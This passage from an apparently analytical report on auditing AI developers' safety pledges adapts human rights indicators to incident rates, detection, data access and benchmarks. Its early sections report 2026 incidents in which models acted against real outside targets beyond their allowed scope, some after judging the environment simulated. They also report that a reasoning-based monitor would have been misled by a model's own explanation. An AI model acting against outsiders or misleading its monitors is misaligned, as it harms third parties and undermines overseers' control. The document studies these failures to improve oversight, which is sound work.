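| Claude Mythos 5 | Roughly 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Roughly 30% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Roughly 30% |

A few dozen independent runs of each model would be enough to detect the fall from 80 to 30 per cent. Telling 30 per cent from 32 with reasonable confidence would take more than 8,000 independent runs of each model, so an auditor should rarely rank two models on so small a difference.

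The percentages count all severely harmful actions equally, however much damage each would have done. They do not account for safeguards around a released model that might block such actions, or cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. It is unclear how well they predict behaviour outside a test. The two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

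A test rate also does not show how often the situation arises in real use. The expected number of harmful actions is the rate multiplied by the number of times the situation arises. The rate for Mythos 5.1 was less than half that for Mythos 5, but if comparable situations arose nearly three times as often in customers' use of the newer model, the expected number would be about the same.

The results for Mythos 5 also show how much a rate depends on the test. It went beyond the scope in 21 per cent of runs in AISI's evaluation, compared with 80 per cent in Anthropic's simulation. Neither figure is the model's overall rate of misbehaviour, and an auditor can compare two models only when both faced the same test.

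A more serious weakness is that tests measure only what their designers thought of. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. It has since added one, which should help with incidents of the same type. But a developer that adds tests after each incident will look increasingly safe on past failures, however likely it is to fail in a new way. The auditor should record when each test was introduced and whether a real incident prompted it.

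### Why more incidents can be good news

A rise in reported AI incidents, like a rise in complaints of torture, may reflect better reporting. The 2026 incidents occurred from January to July, but a plot by date of disclosure would show a sudden surge between July and October. Much of that surge came from companies that started looking for incidents after OpenAI's disclosure, and Anthropic urged other laboratories to do similar reviews.

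Ranking developers by number of reported incidents would put Anthropic near the bottom, partly because it searched so extensively. A developer that didn't search could report no incidents and rank first. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those.

Better reporting is only part of the explanation, and an auditor who attributed every rise to it would miss real deterioration. AISI found the Mythos 5 incident in its own tests, without help from Anthropic's searches, and in Anthropic's later experiments the same model was the most likely of those tested to act against outsiders.

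Even the number of incidents depends on what the auditor counts. Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven runs, because four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same target. OpenAI states that AISI identified 19 events, two of which involved its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 involved models from another laboratory, presumably Anthropic, which counts nine runs. A reader would also need to know the total number of runs for each company's models to judge which company's were more prone to this behaviour.

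### Exposure and detection

A count of events is meaningful only if the auditor pairs it with a measure of exposure, the number of occasions on which the event could have happened. The choice of measure can greatly change the result.

| Exposure | Runs with actions against real targets | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's runs, with internet access switched on | 9 | 43 | 21% |
| Runs in Anthropic's first review | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
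| Transcripts in Anthropic's wider search | 7 | About 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

The last figure is very low partly because the search covered many transcripts in which Claude was doing something unrelated to cybersecurity or had no route to the internet. The event could not have happened in those runs, so they should be left out of the denominator. The first figure comes from conditions that made misbehaviour easy, and with only 43 runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent. The best denominator would probably be the number of runs in which a model could reach outside systems and could not complete its task within the rules, since the worst incidents happened under those conditions.

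The incident count also needs a measure of how reliably incidents are detected. Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is encouraging, but the people who designed the search already knew about those four. Even without that advantage, a search that found four out of four could still miss up to 53 per cent of incidents (95 per cent upper bound, exact calculation).

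A developer can measure detection better by planting artificial incidents in its logs without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers find all of 60 varied cases, the upper bound on the share they miss falls to about 5 per cent. Planted cases should include some in which a model explains its behaviour persuasively. Anthropic found that a new kind of monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

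The following indicators apply this approach to a promise to keep models from harming outsiders.

| Outcome indicator | Exposure | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases in which a model acted against an outside party without permission | Agent runs that could reach outside systems | Share of planted cases found; median days from event to discovery |
| Near misses, in which luck or a safeguard prevented the harm | The same runs | Share of those runs that someone, or a tested monitor, reviewed |
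| Share of test scenarios in which the model broke the stated limits | Scenarios, with the number of distinct situations | Share of apparent passes that a second reviewer confirmed |

Suppose a developer finds four incidents in 100,000 exposed runs one year and eight in 250,000 the next, and its reviewers find 40 per cent of planted cases in the first year and 80 per cent in the second. The number of incidents found has doubled, but the estimated total, including those missed, is 10 in both years, so the estimated rate has fallen from 10 to 4 per 100,000 runs. With counts this small, chance could account for much of the fall, so the auditor should publish the raw numbers and wait for another year or two of data before calling it an improvement.

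## Finding data the developer does not control

An auditor needs data to calculate the indicators, and the developer holds most of the records. If the developer also chooses which tests, incidents and releases to show, the auditor may calculate every percentage correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Who collects the figures

OHCHR sums up its advice on choosing indicators in six criteria whose initials spell RIGHTS. An indicator should be:

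- relevant and reliable
- independent, in how the data are collected, from the party being monitored
- globally meaningful, but adaptable to local circumstances
- based on human rights standards
- transparent in its methods, and timely
- simple and specific

Most of these apply to AI pledges with little change, except that the text of the pledge replaces the human rights standard. Independence is the hardest to achieve.

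OHCHR recommends that monitors use a government's own figures, partly because a state is more likely to accept findings based on data from its own ministries. It adds that someone independent should review the figures periodically. Independence depends on standard methods and on statisticians who can resist political pressure. These safeguards can fail, as the case of Carlos Noriega, the director of Argentina's statistical office, suggests. He left his post in 1976, reportedly because he refused the new military government's requests to tamper with official data. He disappeared into detention the following year and was presumably killed.

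AI developers have nothing like a national statistical office. The staff who log incidents may report to managers whose products look worse when incidents are logged. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider internal audit teams too close to the company to provide credible assurance by themselves. The outside auditor should therefore write the definitions, choose which records to sample and compare them with other sources, even when the developer supplies every record.

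### Four kinds of source

OHCHR draws on records of events, administrative and socioeconomic statistics, opinion surveys and expert judgement. Each has a rough equivalent for AI developers.

Event records describe particular violations, using testimony, press reports and complaints. For AI, they include incident databases, court filings and developers' own disclosures. Such records are incomplete because many violations are never reported. A survey of police abuse in Mexico City, covering late 2003 to late 2004, found that 94 per cent of cases went unreported. Records are also hard to combine when each collector uses different categories. In Sri Lanka, a coalition of civil society groups agreed on common forms and vocabulary to solve this problem. AI incident databases need similar rules. The OECD's, for example, has duplicate entries for the Meta incident.

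Administrative statistics come from an organisation's ordinary work. A state has vaccination registers and prison records, and a developer has test logs, access logs and incident reports. OHCHR also counts laws and policies as administrative data, so a safety framework qualifies too. These records are cheap and up to date, but staff can leave things out or misreport them. Governments can check police records against surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime. An auditor can similarly draw a random sample of model transcripts, look for incidents and check whether each one appears in the company's log.

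Opinion surveys are useful where written records lack information. Residents of the Seven Towers, a social housing complex in Belfast, surveyed their neighbours door to door to find out, among other things, how many were happy with the housing authority's response to their complaints. An auditor could survey a developer's staff confidentially. If nobody raised a safety concern all year, the answers might show whether employees were satisfied or afraid to speak up. Outside testers could report whether they had enough time and access. Both groups are small, so the auditor should publish only totals that do not identify anyone.

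The Future of Life Institute bases its grades on expert judgement. This method is quick, and OHCHR thinks it often captures the overall situation well, but it is less reliable for comparisons over time. DIAL, a research organisation in Paris, surveyed both experts and households about corruption in eight African countries and found that the experts consistently gave higher estimates. The households may have been wrong, but the result still shows that a panel of experts can lean in the same direction. AI safety experts may do so too, since they often read the same reports.

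### What outsiders can see

The amount of public information varies with the kind of indicator. Some facts are missing even from the developer's records.

| Kind | Public | Held by the developer | Often recorded by nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Safety frameworks, terms of use, published whistleblowing policies | Internal procedures and the unredacted safety case | Exceptions that managers agree to in conversation |
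| Process | System cards and some outside test reports | Test logs, release checklists, access logs, minutes | Objections that employees decide not to raise |
| Outcome | Disclosed incidents, press reports, lawsuits | Usage data, internal incidents, near misses | Misuse of downloaded models on private computers |

The annual *Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the most detailed measure of what companies publish. The 2025 edition (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use after release.

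Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 89.4 per cent. By a rough calculation, Cohen's kappa is between 0.75 and 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House commitments. Agreement was probably higher partly because each indicator in the index specifies what a company must disclose and gives an example.

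The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35. (The paper also gives Anthropic's score as 43, but only 46 fits its stated lead of 11 points over OpenAI.)

Several of the results bear directly on safety pledges:

| Disclosure | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Measures to prevent theft of the model | 8 |
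| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Risk evaluations done before release and published with it | 4 |
| Evidence of how well safeguards work | 3 |
| Enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests of safeguards | 0 |
| Detailed statistics on how much people use the model | 0 |

The lack of usage figures, shown in the last row, is a serious problem for outcome indicators because outsiders cannot turn a count of incidents into a rate without them. Some developers don't have these figures either. IBM and Writer told the researchers that they do not receive key information from the businesses that deploy their models.

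The result for theft prevention is more encouraging. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies scored zero on model weight security at the end of 2024. The two studies cover different companies, but Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to disclosures that companies made in response to the index. Precise questions can apparently get companies to disclose information that they did not disclose under a general pledge.

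The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The drop is weak evidence that transparency declined, because Wan and colleagues had changed the test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the others became stricter. The group of companies also changed. Reversals by individual companies are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

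The index also shows why independence matters. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. The published scores imply an average of about 54 for the companies that wrote their own reports and 25 for the rest. The gap may exist because open companies are more willing to take part. But scores rose by almost ten points on average after companies responded to their initial results, so a low score may partly reflect how little effort a company put into answering.

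For the six companies that sent no report, the researchers also tried an AI agent built on Claude 4. It found information that people had missed for an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information that people had found for an average of eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so experts had to check its findings. An auditor could use newer models this way to search public documents more often, if someone still reads the results.

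### What the law adds

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It focuses on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent.

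California's SB-53 gives the state more information about AI developers than it gives the public. Developers must publish a safety framework and post a report before making a new frontier model available (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers*, 2025). They send assessments of catastrophic risk and incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use and employees' reports from the state's public records law, so an auditor cannot obtain them by filing a request. The office must publish annual summaries from 2027, but the information in them will be anonymised and aggregated, so they will not show how any one developer behaved.

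The statute also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or injury. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. The intrusions that developers disclosed in 2026 injured nobody, so most of them probably fall outside the definition. An auditor who relied only on legal filings could miss the best available evidence on how models behave.

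New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, from 2028, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first for a state law. These audits could give an outsider a legal right to see records that developers now share by choice. How much the public learns will depend on what developers must publish afterwards.

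In Europe, the AI Act covers general-purpose models on the EU market, and developers can sign a code of practice to show how they will comply. Seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index had signed the whole code by late 2025, and xAI had signed part of it. The code's safety chapter sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the European AI Office:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
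|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Little of this information has to be made public. Wan and colleagues note that the code only encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation, although the Act does require a public summary of training data. So far, the new laws have informed regulators more than anyone else.

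### How far inside an auditor can go

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor sees and how much it accepts without checking. The table adds a review of public documents for comparison.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public review | Varies | Published documents | Anything the company chose not to publish |
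| Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Test access to versions of one system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice |
| Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of test logs, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, system and decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring |
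| Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Evasion methods that nobody anticipated |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended limited assurance for frontier developers in general and moderate assurance in the near term for the most advanced ones. They did not yet consider the two highest levels feasible.

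Limited assurance is not enough to check most of the process indicators described earlier. The auditor concentrates on one system and largely accepts what the company says about the rest of its work. At the moderate level, an auditor could repeat a sample of the company's tests, confirm that the tested model is the one customers use, and read the records of the decision to release it. Staff interviews and incident histories would help with the indicators on employees' concerns and internal incidents. An audit of a pledge therefore needs roughly moderate assurance, even if the developer's models pose little risk.

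The cost estimates are loose, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI developers or promote auditing, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. But the basic argument does not depend on the figures: someone who sees only published documents cannot tell whether a company followed its own release procedure.

Access does not make an auditor independent if the developer chooses and pays the auditor. In other industries, a client that provides 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees can count as a threat to its independence. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist firm could easily pass that threshold with a single client. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to find other ways to pay auditors, and would require such arrangements at the high level of assurance. Until then, the auditor should at least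 publish who paid, how much of its income came from that client and who could veto publication.

### Secrecy and published conclusions

Developers have good reasons to keep some records confidential. The theft of model weights would be dangerous and would cost the developer money. A detailed test of biological knowledge could help people who want to misuse that knowledge. Privacy law and export controls restrict who may see certain material. A developer may also worry that an auditor who works for several companies will reveal its trade secrets to a rival.

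Other industries handle similar problems by controlling who reads the records. Companies considering a merger use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict. An AI auditor could likewise work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, with different people assigned to different records. Software can also let an auditor run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and AISI have tried one such system, but only on small models not in commercial use.

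Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would then receive the full report. The public would get a summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions, with the auditor's confirmation that the summary is fair. Publishing only a summary answers most of the security objection, but readers can't check the evidence and have to trust the auditor. The auditor can reduce this reliance on trust by publishing its criteria and the counts behind each percentage, which rarely reveal anything a thief could use.

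Companies may also keep more secret than they need to. Anthropic and Google both published enough about their protections against theft to earn the transparency index's point for that item, yet they cited security when they declined to disclose other items. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more than most do, although IBM may have less to lose from disclosure than a developer competing to build the most capable model.

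If a developer refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. The auditor should state which record it asked for, what reason the developer gave and whether the developer offered another way to check the claim. The missing figure's effect on a score depends on the benchmarks.

### A metadata sheet for incident reporting

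The metadata sheet below is for a pledge to report safety incidents.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of known safety incidents that the developer reported on time |
| Kind | Process, for a pledge to prevent harm; outcome, for a pledge to be transparent |
| Incident | An event in which a model harmed an outside party or acted against one without permission, whether or not the law requires a report |
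| Numerator | Incidents reported within 15 days of discovery, or sooner if a shorter legal deadline applies |
| Denominator | All incidents with a deadline in the year, including any that the auditor finds staff knew about but did not log |
| Discovery | The date on which any employee or contractor first recognised the event |
| Valid report | A notice to the responsible authority or, if there is none, a public disclosure |
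| Sources | The incident log, copies of reports with proof of receipt, press coverage, and a random sample of transcripts chosen by the auditor |
| Frequency | Yearly, with results published within three months |
| Breakdown | By severity, and by whether the event occurred in testing, internal use or customer use |
| Published alongside | Number of incidents; median days from event to discovery; number of incidents the auditor found that staff had missed |
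| Known limits | Small numbers; confidential legal filings; no data on private use of downloaded models; a developer that searches less has fewer incidents to report |

Five of Anthropic's 2026 cases can serve as a trial run if public disclosure counts as the report. Anthropic disclosed the first three intrusions six days after discovering them and the false police tip after 11 days. It discovered the fourth intrusion at some point in August and disclosed it nine to 39 days later, so the result is four or five out of five, depending on the discovery date.

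Either figure looks good, but the events had happened up to seven months before Anthropic noticed them, which is why the sheet requires the auditor to publish the time to discovery next to the percentage. The trial also exposes a gap in the definition. A public disclosure does not show when the company told the people affected, such as the Philadelphia police, so a promise to notify victims would need its own indicator.

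### Grading the developer's answers

An auditor will have questions that records can't answer, and how the developer responds to them is evidence of how well it cooperates. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, sorted governments' replies to his letters into five categories, which OHCHR reproduces. These categories adapt well to developers' replies to an auditor.

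| Alston's category | A developer's answer to an auditor |
|---|---|
| Largely satisfactory | Addresses the question and supplies records that substantially clarify the facts |
| Cooperative but incomplete | Clarifies some points but leaves others open, or withholds a record for a good reason and offers another way to check |
| Rejected without adequate substantiation | Denies the problem or refuses access, with little evidence or explanation |
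| Receipt acknowledged | Confirms that the question arrived but provides no substance |
| No response | Does not answer by the deadline |

The categories measure how well a party answered, not whether it behaved well. Alston stressed that even a largely satisfactory reply did not mean a government had complied with human rights law. Similarly, a developer that fully documented its failure to run a promised test would get the best category for its answer, even though it had broken its pledge.

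Google said that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and that a report was coming, which would probably count as cooperative but incomplete. If the auditor had asked only for proof of testing, the same statement would belong in the third category. The auditor should therefore grade each answer separately and publish the question with the grade.

The transparency index shows the range of replies an auditor can expect. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to submit reports. Stability AI and Zhipu AI did not respond. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said this type of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses. The second excuse is hard to accept because the three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to businesses.

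A fair procedure also gives the developer time to answer. Companies in the index had one week to respond initially to the scores, which is short for a question that involves security staff and lawyers. An auditor could allow 30 days, accept factual corrections and publish the company's objections next to the finding. If better evidence arrives later, the auditor can raise the grade but should keep the original grade and both dates on the record. Otherwise, a developer that answers only after bad publicity would look as cooperative as one that answered when asked.

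## Setting benchmarks and combining the scores

Suppose a developer reported 80 per cent of its safety incidents on time. Even if that figure is accurate, an auditor needs a benchmark to decide whether the developer kept its promise. To judge a whole pledge, the auditor also needs a way to combine results, some of which will be missing.

### What a benchmark adds

An indicator specifies what to measure, and a benchmark is the value the auditor expects the indicator to reach. OHCHR explains the difference using the share of one-year-olds who have been vaccinated. A health ministry might aim for 90 per cent because the risk of a measles epidemic drops significantly at that level, or for an increase of ten percentage points because its clinics can manage that much. A country that starts at 60 per cent could reach the second target and still be at risk of an epidemic.

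It helps to keep an indicator separate from its benchmark. A developer and an auditor can agree to count the releases that the developer tested before launch, even if they disagree about how many are enough. If the auditor later raises the benchmark, readers can still compare the indicator's old and new values, and they won't mistake a stricter standard for worse conduct.

OHCHR lists several sources of benchmarks, and most have an equivalent for AI pledges.

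| Source | Human rights example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the commitment | 100 per cent enrolment, from the Covenant's article on compulsory primary education | Testing of every release that a pledge covers |
| The duty-bearer's own target | Britain's commitment to cut health inequalities by 10 per cent by 2010 | A risk threshold in the developer's safety framework |
| Past results | The trend in a country's literacy rate | Last year's median time to discover an incident |
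| Comparison with others | The gap between urban and rural districts | The best result among developers that signed the same pledge |
| A professional standard | World Health Organization guidance on numbers of medical staff | A published scale of security levels for model weights |

Auditors should base benchmarks first on the text of the pledge, because it is what the developer promised. Past results alone are a weak basis, since a company with a poor record gets an easy target. Comparison with other companies also sets an easy target if the whole industry is weak, as SaferAI's low ratings of developers suggest.

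For a developer with only four covered releases in a year, a benchmark of 90 per cent is the same as a benchmark of 100 per cent. The auditor should also state the benchmark as a count, so that nobody thinks it allows an exception.

### Fixed minimums and gradual targets

The Covenant's minimum core obligations apply to every state immediately. Participants in a 2010 workshop in Geneva concluded that states should not set benchmarks for these obligations. HURIDOCS's *Bridging the gap between human rights advocates and scientists* (2020), the report of that workshop, gives the example of non-discrimination, where a government cannot set a target of discriminating 10 per cent less each year.

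An auditor still needs a value to compare the indicator with, but for a core duty that value is fixed rather than negotiated. OHCHR made a similar distinction in its 2011 report, which said that many indicators should vary with a country's circumstances but that those for immediate duties and the minimum core apply everywhere.

To sort AI pledges in the same way, the auditor can ask whether partial compliance delivers part of the benefit. A company that does half the research it promised on societal risks has probably done some good, but one that holds back only three of the four dangerous models it should have held back has still released a dangerous model.

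| Promise | Fixed minimum now | Room for gradual progress |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back a model whose risks exceed a threshold | No exceptions | None |
| Publish a safety framework | In force by the promised date | Detail and quality |
| Test models before release | Every covered release | Better test methods |
| Protect model weights | Basic access controls on all unreleased weights | Resistance to more skilled attackers |
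| Research societal risks | An active programme | Its size and results |

Most promises combine a minimum that must be met now with goals that can be met gradually, and a developer may try to treat the minimum as one of the gradual goals. The Seoul signatories are right that the science of measuring risk is still developing. That justifies improving the tests over time, but developers must still keep the promise to hold back a dangerous model in the meantime.

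The auditor also has to decide what counts as evidence that a developer has met a fixed minimum. If the developer cannot measure a risk well enough to know whether it is below the threshold, the auditor cannot record the promise as kept or broken. The auditor should record it as "unknown" and note that the developer went ahead without knowing.

### Agreeing on a target

For duties that allow progress, someone has to stop the duty-bearer from choosing an easy target. Eibe Riedel, the member of the Covenant committee who had helped Hunt settle on the three labels, designed a procedure for this. He called it IBSA, after its four steps:

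1. Indicators: the state accepts a set of indicators, developed with UN agencies and non-governmental organisations.
2. Benchmarks: about two and a half years after its last report, the state proposes a target for each indicator.
3. Scoping: over the next six months, a committee member checks the proposals with UN agencies and civil society groups, and negotiates with the state over any that look wrong.
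4. Assessment: the state reports its results against the agreed targets, and the committee uses them in its concluding observations.

Scoping is the main safeguard against low benchmarks. Riedel warned that a state left to itself could set them so low that it avoided any finding of breach, and might even claim praise for progress of little value. In his example, the committee member accepts four of six proposed benchmarks, finds the other two too low and reopens discussion of them. If the two sides can't agree, the disputed points go on the list of questions for the state's formal review.

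If a state misses an agreed target, the burden of proof shifts to the state, which has to give its reasons, but it is not automatically in breach. Riedel accepted that a natural disaster, a pandemic or an armed conflict could be a good reason. For the next cycle, a state may have to keep a target it missed or replace one it met.

Researchers tested the first step on the right to food in Colombia, Ghana and Spain. They started with 37 indicators and ended with 23 according to HURIDOCS, or 25 according to OHCHR. The Spanish team wanted to drop eight, including several on access to land and food aid, because these indicators suited countries with widespread hunger and farming economies.

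The later steps had less testing. CESR's *The IBSA Procedure as a Tool of Human Rights Monitoring*, a short review by an advocacy group, notes that scoping and assessment needed further work and that the procedure assumes a state is willing to be honest about its failings. Comparing countries could help show whether a target is reasonable, but treaty bodies prefer to avoid this because it is politically sensitive.

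The Seoul commitments include Riedel's second step, benchmarking, but not his third, scoping. Each developer sets its own risk thresholds, and no outside body has to agree to them. Scoping should catch lenient targets such as xAI's threshold for dishonesty.

An auditor could do the scoping for a pledge, with advice from independent experts, but two features of IBSA would need to change. Its timetable is too slow for companies that may release several models in six months, so the parties would have to agree on targets every year. It also judges each state by that state's own targets. This suits duties that states fulfil gradually, but developers that made the same fixed promise should face the same minimum target.

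Scoping would also be the right time to discuss competition. If a company thinks a target makes sense only when its rivals accept one too, it should say so before the auditor sets the target, because the same argument looks like an excuse if the company makes it afterwards.

### Adjusting for resources

Riedel's procedure uses negotiation to adjust benchmarks to a state's resources. Other researchers have tried to calculate the adjustment. Fukuda-Parr, Lawson-Remer and Randolph (2008), in *Measuring the Progressive Realization of Human Rights Obligations*, proposed what became the Social and Economic Rights Fulfilment (SERF) Index, which sets a country's benchmark according to its income.

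For each indicator, the researchers compare countries' results with their income per person and fit a curve to the best results. This curve, the achievement possibility frontier, shows what the most successful countries have managed at each level of income. The basic score is:

*S* = 100 × (*x* − *m*) / (*F*(*y*) − *m*)

Here *x* is the country's actual result, *m* is a fixed minimum value, *y* is the country's income per person, and *F*(*y*) is the frontier at that income.

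If 80 per cent of children attend school in two countries and the minimum is set at 20 per cent, each country's score depends on the frontier at its income. The poorer country scores 92 if its frontier is 85 per cent, and the richer one scores 75 if its frontier is 100 per cent, because the richer country is further below what its income allows.

The researchers re-estimated every frontier for the SERF Index (2017) and updated them again for the 2025 edition, which covers 1990 to 2022. A country's score can therefore change between editions even if conditions there have not. The Human Rights Measurement Initiative's *HRMI ESR 2025 Methodology Handbook* (2025) describes an adapted version of the index. The organisation also publishes survey information for 52 countries on the groups most at risk of abuse, whom a national score could easily hide.

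Revenue is a poor substitute for national income when the duty-bearer is an AI developer, because it is a poor measure of what the developer can afford. A developer that loses money can still spend its investors' capital. Google DeepMind belongs to a group that earns most of its revenue from advertising, so an auditor would have to choose between measuring the laboratory's resources and its parent's, and the choice could determine the score.

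Computing power is more closely related to the risk, since larger training runs tend to produce more capable models. But a benchmark based on it would be lower for a developer with less computing power, even if more efficient methods let that developer build an equally dangerous model. Some developers also keep secret how much computing power they use.

There are also too few developers to estimate a frontier. If an auditor sets each company's benchmark at the best result of any company with the same revenue or less, the company with the lowest revenue is compared only with itself and scores 100 however badly it behaves. The SERF Index reduces this problem by using data on many countries over several decades, but only about a dozen AI companies have published safety frameworks.

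Even with perfect data, it would be wrong to adjust a fixed minimum for a developer's resources. A small developer that cannot meet the minimum can still choose not to release the model, and its lack of money does not reduce the risk to the people whom the model might harm.

Revenue could still help set benchmarks for gradual promises that depend mainly on spending, such as research on societal risks or payments to outsiders who find flaws. It can also determine which companies have a duty, as the revenue threshold in California's law does. That law does not set a lower safety standard for companies just above the threshold.

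### Twelve indicators for one promise

The example below is an audit of a hypothetical developer's compliance with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below set thresholds. The promise has four attributes: setting thresholds, assessing risks, applying safeguards and holding back the model. Each attribute has one structural, one process and one outcome indicator.

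| Attribute | Kind | Indicator | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Structural | Coverage of published risk thresholds | Every severe risk named in the framework | Met |
| Thresholds | Process | Thresholds that the developer reviewed with outside experts this year | All | Met (5 of 5) |
| Thresholds | Outcome | Serious incidents or near misses that no threshold covered | 0 | Failed (1) |
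| Assessment | Structural | Rule requiring tests during training and before deployment | In force all year | Met |
| Assessment | Process | Covered releases that the developer fully tested before launch | All | Failed (3 of 4) |
| Assessment | Outcome | Dangerous abilities that the developer's tests missed and outsiders found after launch | 0 | Failed (2) |
| Safeguards | Structural | Published safeguards for each threshold | Every threshold | Met |
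| Safeguards | Process | Serious weaknesses that the developer found in testing and fixed before launch | All | Undisclosed |
| Safeguards | Outcome | Share of independent testers' attacks that defeated the released safeguards | At most 1% | Undisclosed |
| Holding back | Structural | Rule to stop development or deployment, with a named decision-maker | In force all year | Met |
| Holding back | Process | Threshold crossings that led to a documented decision to stop or add safeguards | All | Undisclosed |
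| Holding back | Outcome | Days on which a model stayed in development or use with risks above a threshold | 0 | Undisclosed |

Most of these benchmarks are fixed minimums, but the 1 per cent limit on successful attacks is the kind of target that the auditor and developer would agree on during scoping and probably tighten over time.

"Undisclosed" means that the auditor asked for the record and did not get it. If the developer had shown that none of its models reached a threshold all year, the auditor would have marked the process indicator for holding back "not applicable" and removed it from the total, because there would have been nothing to count. Here the developer has not revealed whether any model reached one.

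### Totals with missing results

The developer met five indicators, failed three and did not disclose four. Counting only the disclosed results gives a score of five out of eight, or 62.5 per cent. This method rewards secrecy, because the developer would have scored five out of five if it had also withheld its three failures.

A better method calculates the total twice, first treating every undisclosed indicator as failed and then treating every one as met. The true total must lie between the two figures. If *w* is the weight of each kind of indicator, *a* the number met, *u* the number undisclosed and *n* the total number of that kind, the bounds are:

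lower bound = Σ *w* × *a* / *n*

upper bound = Σ *w* × (*a* + *u*) / *n*

The weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the lower bound is 5/12, or 41.7 per cent, and the upper bound is 9/12, or 75 per cent.

An auditor might reasonably object to equal weights, because writing a rule is easier than following it. Weights of 1/6 for structural indicators, 1/3 for process and 1/2 for outcome would reflect this. The lower bound is then 1/6 × 4/4 + 1/3 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 0/4, or 25 per cent. The upper bound is 1/6 × 4/4 + 1/3 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 2/4, or 66.7 per cent.

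| Weights (structural, process, outcome) | Undisclosed items all failed | Undisclosed items all met |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 41.7% | 75.0% |
| 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 58.3% | 83.3% |

The last row reverses the order, for an auditor who distrusts outcome figures because severe harms are so rare. The same evidence can therefore produce any total from 25 to 83.3 per cent, depending on the weights and on four records that the developer holds. The Seoul text does not indicate which weights are right. An auditor who publishes a total should choose the weights before seeing the results and also show the totals that other weights would give.

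The range also gives the developer a reason to cooperate, because the developer can raise the lower bound only by disclosing good results. If the auditor draws an adverse inference from a refusal, the item counts as failed, which lowers the upper bound by 8.3 points when items are weighted equally. Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments are all lower bounds, since a company got a zero wherever the team found no evidence.

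### Results by tier

A profile shows the results for each kind of indicator without adding them together.

| Kind | Met | Failed | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Process | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Outcome | 0 | 2 | 2 |

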